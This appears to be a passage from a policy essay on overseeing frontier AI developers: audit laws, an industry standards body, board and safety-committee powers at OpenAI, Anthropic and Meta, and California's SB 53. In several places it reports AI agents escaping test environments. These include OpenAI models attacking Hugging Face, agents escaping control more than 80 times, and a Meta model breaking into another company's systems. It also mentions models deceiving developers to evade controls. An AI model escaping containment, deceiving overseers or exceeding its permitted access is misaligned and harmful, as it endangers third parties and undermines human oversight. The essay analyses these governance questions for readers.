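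The conflict rules cover most of the obvious cases. An auditor may not judge its own work or have a business relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. It may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, held a responsible job at the client in the area under audit. Individual auditors may not seek work with the client during the audit, but they can start negotiating a job as soon as it ends, because lawmakers dropped an earlier draft's ban on joining the client for 12 months afterwards. "Reasonable compensation" for the audit does not count as a conflict, although the fee was the main conflict in Gujarat. Licensed accountants can satisfy the conflict rules by following their own profession's standards, and their licensing board handles complaints against them.

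Under AB 1405, the agency may investigate reports of misconduct and can remove an auditor from its register after giving the auditor a chance to fix the problem. The bill also protects an auditor's own employees, the people most likely to know of a breach, if they report one. It does not provide for routine rechecks, so the agency may never learn of a lenient auditor if neither its client nor its staff complains.

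SB 813 requires the agency to publish criteria for independent verification organisations by 1 January 2028. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), allows a nonprofit, a university or a company to apply. The agency must consider whether applicants can assess risks, have enough technical staff, and are free of control by the companies they assess. A verification organisation may accept payment from those companies at market rates, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. This stops a client from paying extra for a good report, but the client can still hire a different organisation the next year. The agency must also write procedures for suspending an organisation over conflicts of interest, false statements or poor cybersecurity.

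Neither law requires a frontier developer to have an audit. SB 813 offers only a modest incentive to volunteer for one. If someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, an audit that followed a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The drafts in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that the original bill offered a much stronger incentive. Courts would have presumed that a developer with a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise.

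Dropping the presumption was sensible. The presumption would have given companies a strong financial reason to look for a lenient certifier, and injured people would have borne the losses from the certifier's mistakes. The drawback of dropping it is weak demand for certification. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that California was building the infrastructure for later audit requirements, and she expects 2027 to be "the year of the AI audit".

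### Illinois requires an audit, Virginia studies a licence

An Illinois law signed in July 2026 requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to be audited every year from 1 January 2028. Illinois is the first American state to require this, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). The frontier AI laws of California and New York have no such requirement.

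The company hires and pays the auditor. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the audit's outcome. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience working with experts in frontier model safety, but the audit clause does not name anyone to confirm this. It also does not specify whether a large consulting contract counts as a "financial interest".

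Auditors get more access than under most voluntary arrangements. They may see everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of the documents the company has published, but the company may require them to work on its premises and may restrict note-taking. The auditor assesses the company's internal controls in detail and reports on whether it has substantially complied with the law. Compliance includes following the company's own safety framework, so the audit is easier to pass if that framework is undemanding.

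The company has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. State officials also receive the redacted copy. Another clause exempts unredacted audit reports that officials hold from freedom-of-information requests, so lawmakers seem to have expected officials to obtain some. But the audit clause gives officials no right to demand one. If the company redacts the worst finding, the officials who enforce the law might not learn of it.

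Publication can also make companies more cautious about which auditors they hire. Cooley, a law firm that advises companies on audits, warns that an audit report could show regulators where to look and become evidence in court. It suggests reviewing the role of legal privilege, which keeps some communications with lawyers out of court. This is ordinary legal advice, but the risks it describes give companies good reason to prefer an auditor who writes mild reports.

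Virginia has not yet chosen a system. Its HB 797 directs a legislative commission to study how the state could license independent AI auditors, and legislators could have a bill in early 2027, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*.

| | Gujarat since 2015 | California | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is an audit compulsory? | Yes, for the more polluting plants | No, for frontier developers | Yes, every year from 2028 for large developers |
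| Who chooses the auditor? | The regulator, at random | The company | The company |
| How is the fee set? | In advance, at a fixed level | By agreement; for verification organisations, not by result | By agreement, but not by result |
| Who approves auditors? | The regulator | The Government Operations Agency | No named body |
| Who rechecks their work? | Academic experts | Nobody routinely; the agency may investigate complaints | No named body |

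Illinois requires the audits but California keeps the register of auditors, and a company can meet both states' rules while choosing its own auditor every year. California's agency does not have to publish its criteria until the day the Illinois requirement takes effect, so the first companies looking for an auditor in Illinois may have no approved list to consult.

### The industry's own standards body

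A body that tests every company's models would be harder for any one company to dismiss than a contractor. In a July 2026 essay, Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, proposed that the United States create such a body to test the most powerful systems before release. It would have "substantial" funding, mostly from industry, to attract talented staff and pay for computing power. On 15 September OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on the idea (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). OpenAI also backs the FRONTIER Act, a bill that would make developers accept outside evaluators.

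The model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit organisation that regulates American stockbrokers. FINRA writes rules, examines firms, and can fine or expel them. Its money comes largely from the firms it regulates but, as with the pooled fee in Gujarat, no single firm can dismiss its examiner. This works because almost every firm that sells securities to the American public has to belong, and because a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises FINRA and approves its rules.

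The planned body lacks the second feature and perhaps the first. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies are going ahead without government oversight and hope to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. A member that dislikes a result could leave, which would badly hurt a body funded by only three founders. The body would be closer to a shared laboratory than to a regulator, but it could still do useful work on common tests, which everyone needs and no one company has much reason to pay for.

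Smaller developers worry about who would write the tests. On 13 September Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He accepted that AI needs guardrails but objected to rivals designing them. Cohere has an interest here, having come last in the comparison of safety frameworks, but Gomez has a point, because a test that costs millions of dollars in computing power would burden Cohere far more than Google, even if its designers thought only of safety.

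Elon Musk has suggested that rivals, including several Chinese companies, should test each other's models before release. But a competitor might exaggerate faults or learn trade secrets, and companies that test each other every few months could informally agree to be lenient.

### Private certifiers or a standards board?

The policy analyst Dean Ball has made a fuller case for leaving most of the work to private bodies. His 2025 paper *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* proposes that government authorise and oversee private organisations that certify developers. Participation would be voluntary, and developers that took part would gain protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. The original SB 813 worked in a similar way. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) lists Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent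 verification, as the source of the bill that became the final law.

The best argument for private governance is that private certifiers could hire specialists at market salaries, revise their methods faster than a legislature can amend a statute, and compete to find better methods.

A weakness of competition between certifiers is that developers would choose among them, and may prefer a cheap, lenient certifier to a rigorous one. Gujarat's auditors also worked in a competitive market under government certification. A government could give developers a reason to avoid lax certifiers if it was prepared to withdraw a certifier's authority, and with it the legal protection of all that certifier's clients. But the government would need enough expertise of its own to recognise laxity, and Ball argues for private bodies partly on the grounds that government lacks that expertise.

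*The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2024) argues for a standing body to develop audit methods and keep them up to date. It argues that publishing more standards without such a body is harmful, because companies can pick among inconsistent ones or ignore them all. The US Congress set a precedent after the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, when it put the auditors of listed companies under a private non-profit board that decides who may audit, investigates auditors and can fine them. A similar board for AI could set one minimum standard for every auditor, so that none could win clients by offering audits that fall below it.

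A single board can also make a mistake that affects everyone at once, or fall under the influence of the few companies whose staff understand the subject. The accounting reform still left clients paying their auditors. Three former SEC chairmen supported mandatory auditor rotation, but Congress did not adopt it.

Concern for their reputation does not always stop auditors from approving bad accounts, though some people rely on it where other checks fall short. Arthur Andersen, one of the world's biggest accounting firms, had a reputation to protect when it approved the books of Enron, the energy company brought down by fraud in 2001. The Transparency Coalition points out that Andersen then collapsed, which is a strong warning to other auditors.

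On balance, the case for a board is stronger, provided that it rechecks a sample of audits as well as writing standards. Private auditors could still compete by using methods that exceed the board's minimum. However, both proposals in their basic form let the company choose its auditor, which is what made leniency profitable for auditors under the old system in Gujarat. A board with the power to appoint auditors would be closer to what worked there.

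### Antitrust

Cooperation between rivals also carries a legal risk. American antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrain trade unreasonably, which can include agreeing to hold back products. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press article *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, they treat company leaders' public support for slower development as an illegal agreement among competitors. Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

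Altman is right about much of the work. Companies that share a test for dangerous biological knowledge can each still release what they like. A rule that bars members from releasing a model that fails the test is riskier, because it limits what customers can buy. An outsider such as Cohere could object if customers began to require a pass on a test that its larger rivals wrote. The more the standards body limits itself to measurement, the lower its risk, but a body that only measures cannot stop a release.

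In November the US Chamber of Commerce published the views of antitrust experts in *AI & Antitrust*. Most of those who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. That seems the right balance for shared testing, since a broad exemption could also protect agreements that have little to do with safety. Companies can learn from guidance what the government is unlikely to prosecute, but it binds only the regulators who issue it, so private customers can still sue, as the subscribers did in September.

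Supervision by a public agency can give firmer protection against antitrust claims. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the US Supreme Court held that antitrust law did not apply to the exchange's fixed commissions because Congress had given the SEC power to supervise them. By launching without a government supervisor, the three companies would give up the part of FINRA's design that could be their best defense against both the subscribers' lawsuit and Gomez's charge of a cartel.

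## What a company board can see and stop

Under the accord, the external auditor reports to the company's directors. Unlike an auditor, the directors can tell the chief executive to hold back a model, and they can replace a chief executive who refuses. Even Business Roundtable, which lobbies for the chief executives of large American companies, accepts this authority. Its *Principles of Corporate Governance* leaves management to run the business but has the board select the chief executive and oversee how management handles risk.

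### Whose interests directors serve

Under Delaware company law, which governs many large American companies, directors owe two main duties to the corporation and its shareholders. They must inform themselves before they decide (the duty of care) and put the company's interests ahead of their own (the duty of loyalty). The OECD, an intergovernmental body whose governance principles many countries use, says a board's chief responsibilities include monitoring managers, achieving an adequate return for shareholders and balancing competing demands on the company.

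Directors do not owe their Delaware duties of care and loyalty to strangers whom the company's model might harm. A board can still withhold a dangerous model, because a disaster would hurt shareholders too. Courts seldom second-guess that decision, or a decision to release the model, if the directors informed themselves and had nothing personal to gain.

Delaware law expects directors to watch for problems in their company. In 2015 three people died in a listeria outbreak traced to Blue Bell, a Texas ice cream maker. Managers had seen positive tests for the bacterium over the previous two years, but the board's minutes recorded no discussion of them. The board had no food safety committee and no regular time for hearing about the subject. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let a shareholder's case against the directors proceed, reasoning that a company that makes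 only ice cream needs a way to bring food safety issues to its board. A developer that sells little besides its models is in much the same position. But the shareholder has to show that directors acted in bad faith, which is hard, and any damages go to the company, not to the people who fell ill.

Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial arm are public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose charters also name a public purpose. Their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against that purpose and the interests of people the company materially affects. The law does not specify how much weight each interest gets, and only shareholders can sue over the balance. In a listed company, they must own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. This legal form therefore helps most when directors already want to give up profit for safety and fear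 a lawsuit for doing so, and it does little to influence directors who would rather launch a model.

### How safety findings reach the directors

Directors learn about a model mostly from the executives who want to release it. At OpenAI, a board committee can demand more information, but only if it knows what to ask for. Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer shared a release decision and the supporting report with the directors before going ahead. That gave the directors time to object, but by then the two officers had decided and other staff were preparing for a launch.

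OpenAI's board has sometimes learned important information late or by accident. Helen Toner, a director until November 2023, has said that the board learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter. The journalist Keach Hagey reports in her 2025 book on Sam Altman that Altman told the board in the winter of 2022 that a joint safety board with Microsoft had approved three enhancements to GPT-4. Toner asked for proof and found approval for only one. Around the same time, Microsoft tested the unreleased model in India without the joint board's approval. According to Hagey, the independent directors found out when an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting in which nobody had mentioned the test.

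The India test involved a missed approval, which is easier to explain to a director than an ambiguous result in a biosecurity test. The directors still learned of it only because one employee spoke up. A later warning may not have reached them. Duball recounts a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored staff's security concerns and that executives sent emails calling for faster model testing. The testing went ahead without adequate security checks. A director who heard only from those executives could have thought that testing was simply on schedule.

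Staff may also be unsure whom they need to convince. Stelling and colleagues found that company safety frameworks often leave it unclear who makes the final decision or has a veto. A company could fix much of this by requiring testers to tell the chair of the board committee, in their own words, the same day a model fails a threshold test. Internal audit, which reports to the board separately, would be slower but could catch cases where the tester never sent the message.

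### Four days in November 2023

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman as chief executive on 17 November 2023, and he was back four days later. Few boards have had more formal power. A non-profit controlled the company, and its directors owed their duty to the mission of making AI benefit humanity, not to investors. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion but had no board seat. Altman and Greg Brockman, the chairman, were two of the six directors. The other four, Toner, Tasha McCauley, Adam D'Angelo and Ilya Sutskever, voted Altman out, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them.

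The directors who dismissed Altman gave almost no details. Brockman quit the same day, and Microsoft soon offered jobs to both men and any colleagues who followed. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, including Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal. Many were loyal to Altman, and many also had money at stake because staff were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Investors also pressed for his return. Three of the four directors who had removed him left the board under the agreement that brought him back.

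The board kept its legal authority throughout. The directors used it to reverse their own decision because they would otherwise have been governing a company with hardly any staff.

The people involved still disagree about why OpenAI's board fired Altman. Toner said in 2024 that Altman had for years withheld information from the board and misrepresented things, including how the company's few formal safety processes worked. Sutskever testified in 2025 that he had written a 52-page memo for the independent directors accusing Altman of a pattern of lying. In their letter, the employees instead called the board incapable of overseeing the company. A law firm hired by the new board reviewed the affair and blamed a breakdown in trust. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the firm found that concerns about AI safety had not prompted the decision. The firm also concluded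 that the directors had acted within their authority, but in haste, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond. OpenAI published only a summary of the review.

Toner's account and the review's conclusion can both be true. A board that can't rely on what the chief executive tells it about safety has a safety problem, even if no dangerous model is waiting for release. But the episode is weak evidence about what would happen if the directors tried to stop a model, because they weren't trying to do that. It is better evidence about dismissing a chief executive, which was the most disruptive thing the board could have done, and it did so without preparing anyone.

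### OpenAI's safety committee

OpenAI set up a Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, with Altman as a member. He left it that September, when Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. The committee gained stronger powers in October 2025, after OpenAI reorganised its commercial business as a public benefit corporation. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds 26% of the shares but can appoint and remove every director of the company.

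The attorneys general of California and Delaware had leverage over that reorganisation because states make sure that charities use their assets for charitable purposes. In its memorandum with California, OpenAI agreed that the committee can require changes to safety procedures and halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own safety thresholds. The committee could therefore block a model that Altman had approved in full compliance with the Preparedness Framework.

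Delaware's conditions require OpenAI's company directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide a safety or security question. Directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation have to balance the two, so OpenAI's directors have a stricter duty on these questions than Anthropic's. Delaware also required the committee's chair to stay off the company's board, though he may attend its meetings, and gave OpenAI a year to have at least two foundation directors who were not also company directors. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who once worked at OpenAI, joined the foundation's board in September 2026, about a month before that deadline. He observes the company's board without a vote.

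Most of the foundation's directors sit on both boards. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in non-profit law whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, thinks the settlement protects the public better than earlier proposals, which would have left the non-profit mainly making grants. But she doubts that people who govern a business with such potential for profit can easily ignore that potential. She also points out that these bodies have to publish very little, so outsiders can hardly tell how well they work. In November 2025 Kolter declined to say whether the committee had ever held back a release, citing the confidentiality of its proceedings.

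The power over releases also cannot prevent harm that models do before release, as when OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face from a test environment. The committee could have demanded better containment under its general authority over safety procedures, but only if someone had told it that the containment was poor.

### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to have five trustees with no financial stake in the company, can appoint and remove four of the seven directors. The founders choose the other three because they hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters.

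They kept that majority when the company went public on 19 November 2026. The founders' votes come from a single Class F share owned by Founder LLC, a company with seven members, including Dario Amodei (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*). Ben Mann, usually counted as a cofounder, is not one of the seven, according to *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* (Dina, 2026). The public can buy only one of the five classes of common stock. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) traces parts of the design to companies that Zuckerberg and Musk control and to the New York Times, where a family-controlled class of shares elects about 70% of the directors.

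This makes it hard for outsiders to pressure Anthropic. Investors who dislike a delay can sell their shares but can't vote out the directors who allowed it. Amodei announced the six-week postponement of the next model's training only 11 days after the shares began trading, which few chief executives of newly listed companies would want to do.

The trustees have no authority to stop a release that Amodei wanted. They would have to persuade or replace the four directors they appoint, and all four would have to vote together, because their majority is only four to three. The trustees would also need to hear about the problem in time. Kevin Frazier, who directs the AI Innovation and Law Program at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement to defer to the board on whether to release a dangerous model. Without such a requirement, the decision normally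 stays with management until the board intervenes.

Frazier calls the trust "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The founders helped choose the first trustees, which may have preserved the company's mission or produced trustees who share the founders' blind spots. Trustees also need to know enough to pick good directors. Anthropic announced Ben Bernanke's appointment as a trustee before the flotation. He ran the US Federal Reserve through the 2008 financial crisis, so he has seen an industry misjudge its own risks, but he is an economist and would depend on others to interpret a capability test.

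The trust is at least difficult to abolish. Anthropic's original 2023 description included a failsafe that let a large enough majority of shareholders change the trust without the trustees' consent, but Stokel-Walker reports that changes now need substantial agreement from several parties. This requirement protects the trust from a sudden revolt but would also make a badly designed trust slow to repair.

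### Meta and founder control

Mark Zuckerberg is chairman and chief executive of Meta. He owns roughly an eighth of its shares, but most of his carry ten votes each, which gives him about 60% of the votes. Meta's directors could in theory dismiss him as chief executive, but he could then vote them out and choose directors who would reappoint him.

Outside shareholders have backed proposals for equal voting rights in several years, often with large majorities of the votes that Zuckerberg does not control, but every proposal has failed. Nasdaq, where Meta is listed, exempts companies controlled in this way from its rule that most directors must be independent. The directors still owe their duties to all shareholders, who can sue. Some sued over Meta's handling of users' privacy, and the directors settled in July 2025 on the second day of the trial. Such a lawsuit can recover money years after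 the harm, but it does little to stop the imminent release of a model.

Meta also has an Oversight Board, which makes binding decisions about content on Facebook and Instagram but has no authority over AI models. Purely advisory boards are even easier to bypass. In 2022, nine of the 11 members of an ethics board at Axon, which makes Tasers, resigned after the company announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting them first.

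Founder control has one advantage for safety, which Anthropic also has. Zuckerberg could delay a model for a year and no investor could remove him for it. But nobody could overrule him if he wanted to rush a release. He drafted the accord, and its top layer at his own company will be directors who keep their seats only as long as he wants them to.

### What makes a committee independent?

The accord quoted in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) calls for an "independent committee of the board of directors", but the quoted text does not define "independent".

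Companies will probably borrow the stock exchanges' definition of an independent director. Under Nasdaq's rules, a director does not count as independent if the company employed them in the past three years or paid them more than $120,000 in a year for anything other than board work. Federal rules are stricter for the audit committee, which oversees a listed company's accounts, and bar its members from taking any consulting fees. Neither set of rules forbids directors from owning shares in the company.

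Share ownership does little harm when directors oversee company accounts, because shareholders generally want honest figures, but it is a conflict of interest for directors on a safety committee. A director with $5 million in shares could lose more from a postponed launch than from a small chance of a disaster that would mostly harm other people. A better definition of independence would exclude anyone with a large holding in the company, its main investors or its biggest customers, and anyone the chief executive can remove. Meta could not meet the last condition without changing who elects at least some of its directors.

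OpenAI has nearly the opposite problem. Its Safety and Security Committee belongs to the foundation, and the chair is not a director of the company that builds the models. On a literal reading, the committee might not count as a committee of the company's board, though it is probably more independent than anything OpenAI's rivals will set up by 31 January. OpenAI would be silly to create a weaker committee to comply.

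The accord also does not require anyone on the safety committee to be able to read an evaluation report, whereas every member of a listed company's audit committee must be able to read a financial statement. In the invented biosecurity case, a careful layperson could ask why four of the checker's 50 requests still got through, but it would take someone with technical training to ask whether those requests were hard enough or whether the model had recognised the test. A committee could manage with one such member and money to hire its own advisers. Qualified people with no ties to any developer are scarce, as they are among auditors.

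Audit committees also have powers that the accord leaves out. Since 2002, federal law has made them directly responsible for hiring, paying and overseeing the external auditor, and has required them to set up a way for staff to complain anonymously. The accord's committee only has to oversee the auditor and receive reports. If management picks the auditor and negotiates the fee, the committee may get a milder report than if it had hired the auditor itself.

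Committee members may be unable to stop a release that executives want. A committee has the powers that the full board delegates to it, and the accord does not tell the board to delegate the power to stop a release. Members can take the dispute to the full board, where the chief executive may have a vote and several allies. If they lose, they can resign. A listed company must disclose within four business days that a director has quit over a disagreement about its operations or policies, and must publish any letter the director wrote about it. Resigning would therefore be an effective way to alert the public, but it would also remove the directors who raised the concern.

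A board could write into the committee's charter that a model stays unreleased while the committee objects, unless a majority of the full board overrules the committee in a recorded vote. Executives would then have to persuade either the committee or a majority of the board before launching the model. OpenAI already uses a similar default for suspected security breaches during training.

### Authority over the chief executive

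The best argument for relying on boards is that nobody else in the company can give the chief executive an order. A board has the legal authority to block a release and can do so within a day, without waiting for a new law or a court ruling.

One argument against relying on a board to stop a company's work is that the staff can leave. OpenAI's directors in 2023 had no duty to investors and did not need Microsoft's consent, but they needed engineers, and another company was ready to hire them all. Frontier developers also depend on outsiders for money and computing power, and many of their staff are paid partly in shares, so a long delay costs the staff money too. If a developer is listed on a stock market, its share price would also react to a halt within minutes.

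The strength of those pressures depends on what the board does. In 2023, OpenAI's staff revolted against the board's unexplained removal of a popular leader. Directors who delayed one model by three weeks and showed staff the worrying test result would be asking them to accept far less. Some employees, including those who ran the test, would support the delay. OpenAI's committee now has formal power to do roughly this, which its predecessors in 2023 lacked.

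The committee's power to delay a release still depends on the board's power to dismiss the chief executive, because a chief executive who ignored the committee would face only the board. At OpenAI and Anthropic, the directors could then dismiss the chief executive with some chance of keeping their own seats, provided that they had kept records, lined up a successor and were ready to explain their decision. They would have a better chance if they had already delayed a few minor releases, because staff and investors would have seen that delays end.

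## What national and state regulators add

A company's directors can hold back a model, but they owe no duty to the strangers it might harm, and outsiders seldom learn whether they considered doing so. Even when a company would rather not cooperate, governments can compel it to hand over information, punish it for false statements, protect employees who report a danger, and forbid the release of a model.

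In the invented biosecurity case, the company could truthfully announce that its model had passed a second test and leave out the checker's finding that four of 50 fresh requests still drew usable answers. A regulator who can demand the checker's file would see that finding. The regulator could order the company to wait, and could fine it if it claimed that nobody had found a problem. The checker could report the matter without losing their job.

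Of the main regimes, only the EU has all four powers, and it could not enforce its rules for frontier models until August 2026.

| Power | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act | US order of June 2026 | FRONTIER Act (a bill) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compel information | Published policies, model reports and incident reports | Documents, answers and access to the model | None | Published policies, audits and incident reports; full access for a licensed verifier |
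| Punish false statements | Up to $1 million per violation | Fines tied to worldwide sales | Only under general law | Up to $1 million per violation per day |
| Protect whistleblowers | Employees who work on the gravest risks | Staff, former staff and contractors who report breaches | None | None in the sponsors' summary |
| Forbid a release | None | Can restrict, withdraw or recall a model | None | Temporary orders against imminent catastrophe |

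### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Lawfare (2025) calls it the first US state law aimed specifically at advanced AI. It applies to any developer that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, but most duties fall on large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

A large developer must publish a safety framework, follow it, and explain any important change within 30 days. With each new frontier model, it must publish a report that summarises its assessment of catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, from one incident. The developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of the risks from models it uses internally. It must report a "critical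 safety incident" to the office within 15 days. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to tell an authority that can respond.

Each company writes its own framework, and the law sets no level of safety that a model must reach. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation if a large developer breaks its framework, misses a report or makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk. A company could easily lose more than that by postponing a launch for a week, so the fine by itself is a weak deterrent. The law also gives companies a reason to promise less, since a statement that a company "may consider" pausing is hard to violate.

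The first public dispute over compliance was about such wording. In February a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model with High cyber capability, without safeguards that its framework required. Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim* (2026) reports that the company denied this, arguing that the framework required those safeguards only if the model could also work autonomously for long periods. If a company can decide what its framework means after releasing a model, the attorney general will have trouble proving a violation.

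Enforcement also requires someone to notice the violation. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for stronger rules, argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance. It relies on press reports, tips from employees and the attorney general's own suspicions.

Supporters of the law see its narrow scope as a strength. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* argues that timely disclosure gives the state the data it needs while leaving companies free to experiment. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. The argument is good if the disclosures reveal what is going wrong.

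*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a November report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, assesses California's law. It observes that dangers that had been hypothetical were documented during the law's first year, including models that exploited unknown software flaws and entered outside databases. The report defends the law as a way for government to collect evidence first, because rules made too early may entrench bad policy, while rules made too late leave people exposed. But it concludes that California must strengthen its capacity for evaluation, make sure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government, and prepare for AI that automates AI research. Too little incident information would be a serious problem for a law meant to produce evidence. The report also leaves basic questions open, such as how detailed a framework should be and how officials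 should sort incident reports.

Another difficulty is that California's regulators recruit from the same few people as the companies they oversee. Since working on the report, one contributor has joined the Office of Emergency Services and another has joined Anthropic, while an adviser, Dean Ball, has gone to OpenAI.

### The attack that fell below the threshold

OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face about six months after California's SB 53 took effect. But the state said the attack did not meet the law's threshold for a report, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

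The reason is the definition of a critical safety incident. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can count without anyone being hurt, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A model could therefore break out of its test environment, steal credentials and enter another company's servers without triggering a report. This threshold is badly placed, because near misses can warn regulators of a danger before it causes serious harm.

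Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thinks Governor Newsom was wrong to veto SB 1047, Wiener's stricter bill, in 2024. That bill would have given developers 72 hours to report a model that acted without a user's request in a way that raised the risk of grave harm. It would also have forbidden the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. Closing the gap in SB 53 will take another statute. Early drafts let the attorney general revise the law's definitions, but under the final version, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* (2025), the Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the legislature.

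California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, relied on older laws instead, suing OpenAI on 16 November for unfair business practices and for creating a public nuisance. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), his complaint alleges that about 700 AI agents took part in the attack, which lasted roughly two and a half days. His office had served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September. Bonta says the company admitted to investigators that agents had escaped its control more than 80 times during tests, though it had told the public about only 27 of those cases.

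If those figures are right, they are the best evidence so far for giving regulators the power to compel information. OpenAI had been more open about the Hugging Face attack than most companies would have been, publishing detailed accounts and letting METR investigate, but the public still knew of only about a third of the incidents. OpenAI may have had reasons to leave some out, since a brief loss of control with no consequences is less serious than an attack on another firm, but a regulator needs the full list to judge which incidents were trivial.

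OpenAI responded that the suit appears to single it out over a challenge that every major AI company has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). That objection is fair, since Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed breaches, but it does not address the charge that OpenAI's safety promises were deceptive.

The money at stake is hard to estimate because it depends on how a court counts violations. The law on unfair business practices allows a penalty of $2,500 per violation by each defendant. If a court treated each of the 53 or so undisclosed incidents as one violation, OpenAI's non-profit and its company would each owe about $130,000. The total would be far larger if the court counted each customer who was misled. Bonta also wants the profits from the alleged violations and a court order changing how OpenAI works, which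 would be more useful for safety. A contested case could take years, and by then the company will be testing very different models.

Two days after Bonta sued, the state government proposed stronger rules, listed in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). The state would set baseline standards itself, replacing SB 53's basic approach of letting each company choose the standard it must meet. Companies would undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment. They would also have to report more incidents and prepare verified procedures for shutting down their models, which the state could order them to use in an emergency. The state could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input. These are recommendations, so California cannot yet order a shutdown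 under them.

### Employees who report a danger

A subpoena works only if investigators know roughly what to ask for, and often an employee has to tell them. SB 53 forbids developers from punishing certain staff for reporting a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law, to the attorney general, federal authorities or a manager who can deal with it. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for these reports, update the employee every month on their response, and give their officers and directors a summary every three months. OpenAI's directors had no such reporting system in 2022, when they learned of an unapproved test from an employee in a hallway.

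SB 53's whistleblower clause protects only employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics of the industry had wanted. An engineer in another department who comes across a disabled monitor may not qualify. Contractors do not qualify, although they often see how tests go wrong. One of Meta's models reached the internet and broke into another company's systems after Irregular, an outside testing firm, misconfigured the test. Irregular disclosed what had happened, but the clause would not protect an employee of such a firm who wanted to warn the state about a client.

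California's general whistleblower law protects employees in any job, but mainly when they report something illegal. This is a serious limit in AI, where a company can lose control of a model without having to report it, as the Hugging Face case showed.

EU law covers more people. Since August 2026 its whistleblower directive has protected workers, former workers, job applicants and contractors who report breaches of the AI Act. But most people who build frontier models work in the United States, and a European rule offers little protection to an engineer in San Francisco whose American employer dismisses her. Congress has considered a national rule at least twice. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced an AI Whistleblower Protection Act in 2025, and a draft House bill of June 2026, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), lists whistleblower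 protections in its table of contents. The FRONTIER Act grew out of that draft, but its sponsors' summary mentions no such section.

### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois have adopted laws that resemble California's. All three reserve most duties for developers with revenue above $500 million.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
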